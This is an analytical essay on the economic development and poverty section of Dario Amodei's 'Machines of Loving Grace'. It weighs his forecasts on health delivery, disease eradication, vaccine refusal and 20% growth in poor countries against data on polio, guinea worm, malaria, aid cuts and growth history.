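# Economic development and poverty in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

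## What does the essay claim about poor countries?

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what the world might look like if AI becomes very powerful and everything goes right. Anthropic does a lot of research on the dangers of AI, and until then Amodei had talked far more about those than about the benefits. He says this was because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can still change the risks, and because AI companies that dwell on the good news "can come off like propagandists". He wrote the essay because he thinks people need hope as well as fear to act together. Its five sections cover physical health, the mind, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. In the third, he asks whether people in poor countries would get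 access to the benefits he describes in the first two. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, but in development economics he calls himself only "an informed amateur", and he would like a group of specialists to write a better version.

### Powerful AI and its limits

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence". He uses it to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots, laboratory equipment and people. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

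All his forecasts cover the 5 to 10 years after such a system exists. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it likely if AI kept improving at its established rate for another year or two. That would put the end of the forecast period between 2032 and 2038, so events in poor countries so far can't confirm or refute the forecasts. The system may also arrive later than that estimate, since in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 2026, he called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on their risks can keep up.

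Amodei borrows an idea from economics to consider how much a country of geniuses would change, and how fast. The marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from adding a little more of that input while everything else stays the same. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. He proposes treating intelligence the same way. Returns to intelligence are high where better thinking alone improves the outcome a lot, and low where something else that is needed is scarce. Economists call these other inputs complements. For a rural clinic, they might be electricity, a refrigerator, patient records and a nurse, and a brilliant diagnosis does little good without them.

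He lists five things that limit or complement intelligence:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster because the experimenter is clever.
- Data may be missing, and more thinking does not replace it.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and politics. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both worked technically, and in his view regulation or misplaced fear held them back.
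- Physical laws set limits that no one can argue with.

Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to severely limit what AI can do at first, and expects AI to find ways round many of them over time. He therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days ("it isn't magic fairy dust") and the idea that it would add very little because data and society set the pace. Even in biology, where he thinks more intelligence would help a lot, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years and is very sceptical of getting a century's worth in one. The constraints that come from people matter most for poor countries, and he thinks an AI with good values should be unwilling to override them.

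### Measuring the gap

GDP per capita is a country's yearly output divided by its population. To compare countries, economists convert their outputs into one currency, using either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP). Converting at market rates shows roughly what a country can afford to buy from abroad. PPP corrects for the lower cost of rent, haircuts and food in poorer countries. If an average income converts to $2,000 at market rates but buys at home what $5,000 would buy in the United States, the PPP figure is $5,000, which makes the country look less poor.

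Amodei puts GDP per capita at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than 37 to 1. He does not say whether he uses market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP), but the African figure fits market rates. At PPP, it would be well above $2,000 and the ratio would be much smaller. The market figure is a better guide to whether a health ministry can pay for imported drugs or foreign computing services, while the PPP figure is a better guide to how people live.

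Catch-up growth is growth in a poorer country fast enough to narrow this gap, largely through adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. Whether growth counts as catch-up therefore depends on how fast the rich country is growing. If both economies grow at 10% a year, the poor one gets richer quickly, but the ratio stays at 37 to 1 and the difference in dollars widens every year.

### From the income gap to grounds for hope

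Amodei starts by distinguishing between developing a cure and ridding the world of the disease, since many existing treatments have still not reached everyone. His earlier section on biology predicts reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, but leaves open whether they will disappear everywhere, because that depends on poverty and inequality, which he now addresses. If AI raised growth and quality of life in rich countries but did little for poor ones, he writes, we should call it a "terrible moral failure" and a blemish on the medical victories. Ideally, AI would help the developing world catch up even while it transforms the developed one.

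He is less sure of this than of the science. Intelligence can solve laboratory problems, often by working around complexity and missing data, but people constrain an economy in many ways, and it is very complex in itself. He doubts that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of whether a central planner could ever know enough to run an economy as well as prices and markets do. He suspects an economy resembles a chaotic system, which people have to manage in a mostly decentralised way. In a footnote he reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Either way, he thinks governments neither will nor should hand economic policy to an AI. Another obstacle is that some people will distrust treatments that work.

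Amodei writes that poor countries also face corruption in government and business, which deepens poverty and is in turn made worse by it. He says any AI-made development plan has to account for corruption and weak institutions.

Amodei is hopeful because people have eradicated diseases and many countries have gone from poor to rich. He argues that the decisions behind those successes show high returns to intelligence despite human obstacles, so AI can probably make such decisions better than people do now. He adds that AI might find targeted measures that get around the obstacles. He also gives a moral reason for the effort, which he calls more important: "we have to try". He says AI companies and the governments of rich countries must both do their part, and that success is not guaranteed.

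The weakest step in Amodei's argument is the one from past successes to AI's usefulness. In biology, he offers evidence that intelligence is the scarce input. The same few researchers make major discoveries repeatedly, successful projects often began with little money or as afterthoughts, and many discoveries could have come years sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. For economic policy, he offers no comparable evidence and writes that the high returns are "clear". A country that grew rich through good decisions shows that decisions matter, but not that the countries which stayed poor lacked good ideas. A finance minister may know exactly which subsidy to abolish and be unable to do so because the government's allies depend on it for their income. A cleverer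 adviser would change little there. Amodei's remarks on corruption allow for such cases, but he does not say how common they are, and his argument depends heavily on that.

### Six topics and how sure he is of each

Amodei applies this reasoning to six topics. On some he states his confidence outright; on others only his choice of words gives it away.

| Topic | What he expects, hopes or fears | How sure he is |
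|---|---|---|
| Health | Perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years. | "perhaps most optimistic" |
| Economic growth | Better economic decisions and the spread of new technology could together bring growth of 20% a year. | "hopeful, though not confident" |
| Food | Better crops and supply chains could bring a second Green Revolution, after the great rise in harvests of the 20th century. | Gives no grade, only what could happen |
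| Climate change | AI-aided research could make it far cheaper to limit warming, which will hurt poor countries most. | Sees "good reason to think" so, though technology is not the only obstacle |
| Inequality within countries | Markets should bring the price of new treatments down, and citizens should demand access to them. | More optimistic than about the gap between countries, above all for rich countries |
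| Opting out | Some people may refuse AI's benefits and fall ever further behind those who accept them. | "concerned", but suspects the problem will fade |

Amodei's premises explain why he puts health before growth. A health campaign can succeed through a few central decisions and good logistics, but faster growth needs governments to take advice they may not want. He expects some governments to be enthusiastic about AI advisers and others to be sceptical. He raises the "important question" of how to get them to adopt the advisers while respecting their right to decide for themselves, but he proposes no answer.

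Amodei gives two reasons for optimism about inequality within countries: markets work better in the developed world, and governments there respond more to their citizens and are more capable of running programmes for everyone. Both reasons concern access to treatments, and both are weaker in poor countries. Inequality of wealth seems harder to him, and he leaves it to his final section, on work, where he admits he has no clear answers.

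Some of the numbers are forecasts and others are goals. Amodei forecasts that 5 to 10 years is "a reasonable timeline" for about half the health benefits to spread. He separately proposes the goal of making the developing world substantially healthier by then than the developed world is today. The 20% growth rate is also a goal, not a prediction. He calls it a "dream scenario" and says it is "not what happens by default".

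Amodei sums up his view somewhat loosely. At the end of the development section he hopes that AI will let the developing world "at least surpass where the developed world is now", and in the same paragraph he says that those who are behind will not fully catch up, at least in the first few years. The two statements are compatible, because a country could pass the developed world's 2024 living standards and still be further behind it than when it started. Even those standards are higher than his dream scenario for the poorest region, since 20% growth would, by his own account, bring sub-Saharan Africa only to China's present income per head. A page later, he writes as if AI will "structurally" relieve poverty, though he sees no such tendency for peace and democracy. That is a stronger claim than "hopeful, though not confident". He may mean only that poverty will fall, which it can do substantially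 without poor countries catching up, but the cautious phrase is the better guide to his view on growth, because he wrote it about growth.

### Poor countries in the later essays

Amodei has since published longer pieces on the risks of AI and on policy, but they devote very little space to poor countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of powerful AI, he recalls suggesting in 2024 that sustained GDP growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, 10% was the rate that several East Asian economies had reached in the late 20th century, and 20% was the dream for the developing world. The later essay omits both the region and the word "dream", which turns a hope for poor countries into a general expectation about economies with powerful AI.

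Amodei mentions the developing world once in his 2026 essay. He writes that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV/AIDS abroad, have saved tens of millions of lives there, and he uses this to rebuke wealthy people who think philanthropy is useless. He also fears a "geographic inequality" in which Silicon Valley becomes an economy running at its own speed and leaves the rest of the world behind. Poor countries would presumably be among those left behind, but he does not single them out. He again worries about an underclass, this time made up of people whose work AI can do and who have nowhere else to go, rather than the people who refuse AI, as in 2024. He does not discuss catch-up growth. He treats the taxes he recommends as a matter for domestic governments and does not say whether any of the money should go abroad.

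Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* is mainly about the United States, though he thinks most of its proposals apply elsewhere. He mentions developing countries in one sentence, where he writes that a coordinated approach to useful applications of AI "could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries". His example is common rules that would speed up the testing and approval of medicines. This is part of his plan for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and economic benefits among its members and put countries outside it at a disadvantage. In the governance section of the 2024 essay, he had already suggested that democracies offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for support of their strategy. A poor country's access would then depend partly on its foreign policy, which is hard to reconcile with his claim, in the development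 section, that leaving no poor country out is a moral imperative. He does not address the conflict in either essay. The 2026 essay also has no growth target for poor countries and does not discuss the income gap or people who refuse the technology.

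## Would new medicines and other technologies reach the poorest people, and would people accept them?

Amodei forecasts that perhaps 50% of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but he doesn't say what the 50% is a share of. Having half of the new treatments on sale somewhere in every capital city would arguably meet the forecast. A stricter reading would require the average person in Chad to gain half as many healthy years as the average person in Switzerland, which would be much harder. The timing is also tight. He expects the new biology to arrive during the same 5 to 10 years, so a drug finished in year seven would have at most three years to reach a village clinic.

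Amodei's more ambitious goal for that period is to make the developing world substantially healthier than rich countries are today. Life expectancy is about 62 years in sub-Saharan Africa and about 80 in high-income countries. The United States went from about 62 to 79 between 1940 and 2024, so he is asking Africa to do in a decade what took America more than eighty years. That is conceivable because much of what helped America (vaccines, antibiotics, clean water, blood-pressure pills) already exists. But the gap has lasted for decades despite those inventions, and what AI could do about it depends on why it has lasted.

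### Finishing off polio and guinea worm

Amodei's main precedent is disease eradication. Top-down campaigns eliminated smallpox in the 1970s, and he writes that polio and guinea worm are nearly gone, with "less than 100 cases per year". Epidemiologists help such campaigns by combining case reports with data on where people live and travel to estimate where an infection is spreading undetected and where to send staff next. *From maps to action* (Utazi, 2026) describes new maps of guinea worm risk meant to support eradication in Africa. Amodei thinks AI could do this modelling better than people and greatly improve the logistics of distribution.

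Guinea worm has no vaccine or medicine. People catch it from contaminated water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin. In 1986 there were an estimated 3.5 million cases a year. There were 15 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to a provisional count in *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) by the Carter Center, the American charity that leads the campaign against the disease. The campaign's work isn't intellectually hard, but it takes a lot of people. Hundreds of thousands of trained volunteers teach their neighbours how to avoid the worm, and people who report a case get a cash reward. In 2025 health workers investigated more than a million reports, nearly all within 24 hours.

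The remaining difficulty is that animals carry the same worm. The Carter Center's country figures for 2025 add up to 683 infected animals, slightly more than the year before, with 445 in Cameroon and 147 in Chad. No one can declare the disease eradicated until animals are free of it too. Better models could help find where animals pick up the worm, but someone would still have to keep the animals away from the water.

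Polio is further from eradication than Amodei's figure implies. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026), a weekly table, lists 6 cases of wild polio in 2021, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Each count is under 100, but includes only cases caused by the wild virus. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which can spread where too few children are immune and regain the power to paralyse. The WHO tables show 463 of these vaccine-derived cases in 2024 and 245 in 2025. Five African countries recently stopped such outbreaks, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026).

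Wild polio now persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. By 24 October 2026 there had been 48 cases worldwide that year, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Afghanistan had 42 of them, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. KabulNow (2026) also lists insecurity and reluctant communities, and reports that WHO has urged the Taliban authorities to look for feasible ways to vaccinate from house to house. An AI could predict very accurately which valley the virus will reach next, but that would help little if vaccinators can't go from house to house there. Funding gaps also threaten eradication, according to Bukhari's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (2026).

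Health campaigns still succeed in poor countries without powerful AI. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease, up from 42 at the end of 2020, according to WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026). Eliminating a disease means ending it, or ending it as a public health problem, within one country, which is easier than eradicating it worldwide. These successes support Amodei's view that campaigns work, but they don't show how much extra intelligence would help.

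### Treatments that are easier to deliver

Amodei's stronger argument is that better biology can make delivery simpler. His example is malaria. People can catch it repeatedly and need treatment each time, so a single-dose vaccine would save a lot of effort.

The two malaria vaccines in use, RTS,S and R21, need four doses. Children get the first three about a month apart, starting at around five months old, and the fourth about a year later. In WHO's pilot programmes for RTS,S in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, deaths from all causes apart from injury fell by 13% among young children eligible for the vaccine. More than 20 African countries had begun offering one of the vaccines by the end of 2025. Many children miss the fourth dose because it falls due at an age when families have few other reasons to visit a clinic. A single-dose vaccine would remove that problem, so in this case a new invention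 could make up for weak delivery.

He also suggests attacking the animals that carry disease, for example by releasing mosquitoes infected with a bacterium that blocks the disease. He writes that these mosquitoes then infect all the others, which is roughly right, although the bacterium, *Wolbachia*, passes from mothers to their eggs rather than between adults. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, her eggs don't hatch. Infected females therefore leave more offspring, and the bacterium spreads through the local population over some months.

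Utarini, Indriani, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Wolbachia-Infected Mosquito Deployments for the Control of Dengue*, tested this in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. They divided the city into 24 areas and released the mosquitoes in 12 of them, chosen at random. People in those areas had 77% less dengue and 86% fewer hospital admissions for it than people in the other 12. This is excellent evidence that the method works against dengue, but a different kind of mosquito carries malaria, and no one has shown a comparable result for that disease.

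Gene drives would need even less work. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and gets the cell to copy the drive into the gap, so almost all the offspring inherit it. This lets the drive spread even if it harms the species. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 Gene Drive Targeting Doublesex*, Kyrou, Hammond, Galizi and colleagues (2018) describe a drive they built that sterilizes female malaria mosquitoes that inherit two copies. Their caged populations died out within 7 to 11 generations.

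Outside laboratory cages, the obstacle to gene drives has been political. On 11 August 2025 the research consortium Target Malaria released genetically modified male mosquitoes in Burkina Faso. They did not carry a gene drive and were only an early step towards one. Eleven days later the government ordered the project to stop and the researchers to destroy their samples. Amodei likes methods such as gene drives because they need "one or a few centralized actions" instead of the treatment of millions of people. But a single government can block a method that depends on one central action. Because mosquitoes cross borders, a cautious neighbouring country also has reason to object.

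### Money, staff and records

Amodei was an early donor to GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and learned from it that some health charities are far more effective than others. He hopes AI-accelerated efforts would be more effective still. Choosing more effective programs could save many lives on a fixed budget, but health aid has shrunk. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, in *Financing Global Health 2025*, estimated that it fell from about $50 billion in 2024 to about $39 billion in 2025, mostly because the United States cut its contribution.

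*Evaluating the Impact of Two Decades of USAID Interventions* (Cavalcanti et al., 2025) projected that cuts to American aid could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. It compared death rates in countries that had received more American aid with rates in countries that had received less, and assumed the relationship would continue. The true number could be much lower if other donors or the countries themselves replace part of the funding. Choosing the right health programmes matters more when the budget is smaller, but the lack of a good ranking of programmes didn't cause these cuts, and an AI adviser can't restore the lost funding.

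AI can help clinics where doctors are scarce. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, according to the economist Daniel Björkegren in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. They compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health, and had independent doctors review a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, patients did not report significantly better recovery. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, also took part in the study.

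Those clinics also had the electronic records, trained clinicians, and medicines that the tool needed. Björkegren argues that many clinics in poorer countries don't record their work in a form AI can use, which limits what AI can understand or do there. The research group Rethink Priorities reaches a similar conclusion in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). It advises funders to pay for staff and delivery systems along with AI tools, because new diagnostics still depend on trained workers and working supply chains.

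Some diseases do need new drugs or vaccines. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. The 12% is plausible only if it includes malaria and tuberculosis, but the imbalance is real. AI could shorten the search for treatments and vaccines. Companies would still prefer to look for drugs that rich patients can buy, so governments or charities would have to pay for the research or promise to buy the resulting products.

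On this evidence, 50% within ten years looks possible for single-dose vaccines and cheap pills if someone pays for them, but much too high for care that needs a well-run clinic.

### Who gets the treatments within a country?

Amodei expects some people to worry that life extension and drugs that improve thinking will be "only for the rich". He trusts markets and public programmes to prevent this in developed countries, and points to how quickly mobile phones became cheap.

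Hepatitis C is a good test, because a pill that cures nearly everyone who takes it has existed since 2013. A course first cost $84,000 in the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2023 that only about a third of Americans diagnosed over the previous decade had cleared the virus. Egypt, a much poorer country with far more infections, got the price of locally made pills below $50, tested over 60 million people and treated more than 4 million. Markets brought the price down, but only where patents did not prevent it. Egypt ran a universal programme, while the United States did not, despite having greater means to do so. This weakens Amodei's case for rich countries and should make him more hopeful about some poor ones.

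### Food and climate

Amodei hopes that AI, with the help of genetic engineering, will repeat the Green Revolution, which relied on new crop varieties, fertilisers and pesticides. The first Green Revolution helped wheat and rice farmers in Asia the most. It did much less for African farmers, who grow many other crops and depend more on rain.

The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, explains why that gap has lasted. Agricultural research is concentrated in the United States and focuses on American crops and conditions, and research on poor countries' crops usually costs too much to be worth doing. If AI made it much cheaper to breed and test new varieties, some of that research could become worthwhile for the first time. This is one of the better arguments for Amodei's optimism, since it explains why AI could help poor farmers more than rich ones, whose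 crops have already been studied. But plants still take a season to grow, and Rethink Priorities finds that distrust, fear of risk and badly working markets have long kept farmers from adopting new technology.

Weather forecasts are easier to spread. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tested monsoon forecasts made without AI, using a randomised trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. According to Rethink Priorities, text-message weather services that also did not use AI have raised yields in sub-Saharan Africa by 66% at the top of the range. AI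 would help by making forecasts more accurate in the tropics, where they have been worst.

On climate change, Amodei expects AI-aided research to improve clean energy, carbon removal, and lab-grown meat. He argues that if cutting emissions became cheap, many objections to it would lose their force and poor countries would be freer to grow. That is reasonable where the objection is cost. But solar power is already cheap to build, and African governments and companies pay much higher interest on the loans to build it than those in rich countries do, so cheaper loans would help more than better panels. AI also uses a lot of electricity, and Rethink Priorities warns that without cleaner power it may add to global warming.

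### People who refuse

Amodei worries that some people might refuse new technologies even when they are available, as some now refuse vaccines. He calls this the opt-out problem. The people least able to make good decisions might reject tools that would improve their decisions, fall further behind and perhaps become a "dystopian underclass". He thinks it would be wrong to force people to accept the technologies, so he suggests teaching them more science, perhaps with AI's help.

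Amodei suspects the problem of people refusing new technology will fade, because movements against technology are "more bark than bite". He writes that most people eventually adopt a technology, at least when they can choose individually. Lasting refusals, such as the rejection of nuclear power, tend to be collective political decisions.

Vaccination figures mostly support Amodei's view of individuals. According to the CDC, a record 3.6% of American children starting kindergarten in the 2024–25 school year had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, which is still a small minority. But a small minority can be enough to let an infectious disease spread. About 95% of people need to be immune to stop measles from spreading, and only 92.5% of those children had had both doses of the measles vaccine. The country had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992. Many of those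 children went to schools that require vaccination, which is a mild form of the coercion that Amodei rejects. He doesn't discuss such rules, and refusal might be more common without them.

The premise that people refuse because they decide badly is weaker. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a fake vaccination campaign in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, found that vaccination rates then fell by 23 to 39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, compared with districts where that support was weak. Parents there had a real reason for suspicion, which more science lessons would not have removed. People might distrust an American company's AI for similar reasons.

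So far, people in poorer countries seem to welcome AI more than people in rich ones. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Björkegren cites interviews by Anthropic, Amodei's company, with similar results. Both probably leave out the very poorest people, since many of them are not online. Björkegren adds that rich countries may block uses of AI that poorer ones allow. For example, a proposed New York law would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licensed professional.

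Many people who go without a technology were never offered it. WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that 14.3 million infants received no vaccines in 2024. Half of them lived in 26 countries affected by war, weak government or humanitarian crisis, though these countries had only a quarter of the world's infants. These children are falling behind in the way Amodei fears, but mostly because no one reached them. Treating them as having opted out would lead to persuasion campaigns in places that need vaccinators and safe roads.

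Governments can also refuse on everyone's behalf, as Burkina Faso's did. Amodei's distinction implies that these refusals will last longest, and they threaten the methods he considers easiest to deliver. People can't opt out of a gene drive individually once the mosquitoes are released, so the decision has to be collective. If it is wrong to force a treatment on one person, it is hard to see how a government could justify releasing the mosquitoes without first getting some form of consent from the people who live among them. Amodei doesn't say what form that consent should take, or how large a minority should be able to stop a release.

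## Could poor economies grow by 20% a year?

Donors can pay for a poor country's vaccines for a while, but in the long run the country needs a bigger economy to pay for them itself. In Amodei's dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from AI-enabled economic decisions, which he thinks could match or beat the 10% a year that several East Asian economies reached in the late 20th century. The other half would come from the natural spread of AI-accelerated technology, such as cheaper energy, transport drones, better building materials and medicines that keep people fit to work. He writes that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per capita in 5 to 10 years and raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level.

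### The arithmetic

At 20% a year, an economy grows to 2.5 times its original size in five years and 6.2 times in ten. Amodei's figure of $2,000 GDP per capita for sub-Saharan Africa would become about $5,000 and then $12,400. China's GDP per capita was about $13,300 in 2024, according to World Bank data. Sub-Saharan Africa would be at less than half that level after five years and would need slightly more than ten to reach it.

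That calculation treats the 20% as growth in income per person, but Amodei writes about GDP growth, which normally means growth of the whole economy. Africa's population grows by about 2.5% a year. If the whole economy grew by 20% a year, income per person would grow by about 17% a year and reach $9,700 after ten years. It would take twelve years to match China's.

The claim about passing the United States is less accurate. To reach Amodei's US figure of $75,000 per person within ten years, a country has to start at about $12,100 or more. China, Mexico and Turkey meet that threshold, but most developing countries don't. The results are very different at purchasing power parity (PPP). This table applies ten years of 20% annual growth per person to rounded World Bank figures for 2024, except for Africa's figure at market exchange rates, which is Amodei's.

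| | Start, market rates | After ten years | Start, PPP | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $2,000 | $12,400 | $5,000 | $31,000 |
| India | $2,700 | $16,700 | $11,200 | $69,000 |
| Indonesia | $4,900 | $30,000 | $16,400 | $102,000 |
| Brazil | $10,300 | $64,000 | $22,300 | $138,000 |
| China | $13,300 | $82,000 | $27,100 | $168,000 |

American GDP per capita was about $86,000 in 2024, both at market rates and at PPP. At PPP, ten years of 20% growth would take Indonesia and Brazil well past that figure and India fairly close to it. Africa would reach China's 2024 level in a little over nine years. Amodei's conclusions therefore roughly hold at PPP over the full ten years, but his starting figure for Africa fits market rates.

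The market-rate test is somewhat too harsh, because poor countries' prices and currencies tend to rise as they get richer. Between 2000 and 2020 China's real output per person grew about fivefold, but its GDP per capita in dollars grew about elevenfold, partly because the dollar lost value. A country that grew by 20% a year in real terms would probably do better in dollars than the table shows, but it is hard to say how much better because no large economy has sustained that rate.

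### East Asia's best decades

Amodei's precedent is real but narrower than he suggests. By official figures, China grew by about 10% a year from 1978 to 2010. Japan came close from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, before the period he names. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong mostly averaged 7 to 9% over their long booms and reached 10% in their best stretches. *The Growth Report* (2008), by the Commission on Growth and Development, a group of policymakers and economists, found that only 13 economies since 1950 had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or more.

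Growth of 20% a year is rare, but Guyana managed at least that every year from 2020 to 2024. It has fewer than a million people and had just started pumping a great deal of offshore oil. Amodei credits East Asia's planners with resisting reliance on natural resources, so Guyana is unlikely to be the model he has in mind.

Fast growth also tends to fade. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that periods when income per person grew by more than 6% a year had a median length of nine years. Growth then typically fell to about 2%, close to the world average. This is a limited problem for Amodei's forecast, because he needs only five to ten years of fast growth. It is a bigger problem for his claim that growth decisions "exhibit high returns to intelligence". Countries often keep much the same officials and policies from one decade to the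 next while their growth rates change a lot, so luck and outside conditions must explain a good part of the successes.

Economists also disagree about what the planners contributed. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young split the growth of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and 1990 into its sources. Most of the growth came from more people working, more schooling and very high investment. Productivity growth, the part these don't explain, was only 0.2% a year in Singapore and 2.3% in Hong Kong, with the other two in between. Other economists have estimated higher productivity growth. But if Young is even roughly right, good decisions worked largely by getting people to save, study and move into factories, and even better planning couldn't fit a generation's schooling into five years.

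Investment would also be an obstacle to 20% growth. A country's buildings, roads and machines are typically worth about three years of its output. For them to grow by 20% a year, the country must invest 60% of its output, plus perhaps 15% to replace what wears out. Growth of 10% would require 45%, close to what China invested at the height of its boom. Sub-Saharan Africa invests a little over 20%. Foreign lenders could cover some of the difference, and AI might make building much cheaper, but AI would have to do so very early in the ten years.

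The two halves of Amodei's 20% also overlap. East Asian countries grew fast largely by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already had, and good policy helped them do it. The 10% he assigns to decisions therefore already includes a lot of growth from adopting technology. To get another 10 points from technology, AI would have to produce inventions useful enough to double the fastest catch-up growth on record.

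### What forecasters expect

Growth in developing economies is far below 20%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts 3.7% for 2026 and 4.4% for 2027, as the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026) reported in October. The World Bank expects 4.3% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2026, which it considers too little to reduce extreme poverty substantially, according to allAfrica's *Liberia: World Bank Sees Stronger African Growth* (2026). At that rate, after accounting for population growth, average income there would take about 40 years to double.

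Some economists have tried to estimate what AI would add to growth. Their forecasts are short-term, and none of these economists assumes Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) projects potential growth, the rate an economy can keep up without overheating. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. Advanced economies gain more, from 1.2% to as much as 3.6%, because more of their work suits AI and more of their firms use it.

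Such estimates usually come from measuring how much AI improves particular tasks and multiplying by those tasks' share of the economy. The results depend heavily on how AI is currently used, as the World Bank itself warns, and they leave out anything AI might invent. The method is a fair guide to what chatbots will do for Kenyan accountants over the next few years, but a poor guide to what powerful AI would do.

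The World Bank nevertheless launched the report in language much like Amodei's. *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries "do in a decade what might otherwise take a century", provided governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. The century refers to problems such as the shortage of doctors and farm advisers, whose training takes generations. It can't refer to GDP, because ten years of growth at 4.9% instead of 4.1% would leave an economy only about 8% larger.

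Businesses are more hopeful than the economists. For the same report, the World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms in the United States and six developing countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. It asked how much more AI would help them produce in three years with the same workforce. Firms in the developing countries expected 11% on average, and 21% if AI advanced rapidly. Even the 21% gain would take three years, while Amodei's dream requires roughly that much growth every year. The survey also left out farms and informal businesses, where most people in the poorest countries work.

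The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a reason to expect modest growth even from very capable AI. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that the weakest link in a process limits the whole of it. If software became free, firms would use more of it, but they would still need land, energy and people to move things. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of what goes into the economy. GDP rises by 19% in total, and that gain would probably take decades to arrive. Cognitive labour makes up a smaller share of poor economies, so on this reasoning they would gain less. Amodei could answer that his AI also directs robots and invents better ones, which would strengthen the weak links.

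*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) assesses how likely the world economy is to grow even faster, by more than 30% a year, at some point before 2100. Income per person in frontier economies has grown steadily for 150 years, but over 10,000 years world growth has sped up enormously. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This cycle stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI that can replace workers could restart it, because an economy can build more computers much faster than it can raise more people. This is a good reply to the objection that 20% growth has rarely happened. But it concerns the world as a whole, and the new growth could begin wherever the computers are, which may not be in poor countries.

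### AI finance ministers and central bankers

Amodei's "AI finance ministers and central bankers" would pull "a few key levers", as he thinks East Asian planners did, and leave the rest of the economy to markets. South Korea's government, for example, steered cheap loans towards firms that met export targets. It could judge firms by how much they sold abroad, so it did not need to know what every customer wanted. Amodei's doubts that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem therefore don't rule out the idea.

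An AI would need accurate data to use even a few policy levers. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians updated their methods and found that the economy was 89% larger than they had thought. An AI setting the country's interest rates a year earlier would have relied on an estimate of about half the economy's real size. AI could help gather better statistics from satellite images or mobile payments, and this is probably one of its more useful jobs in government.

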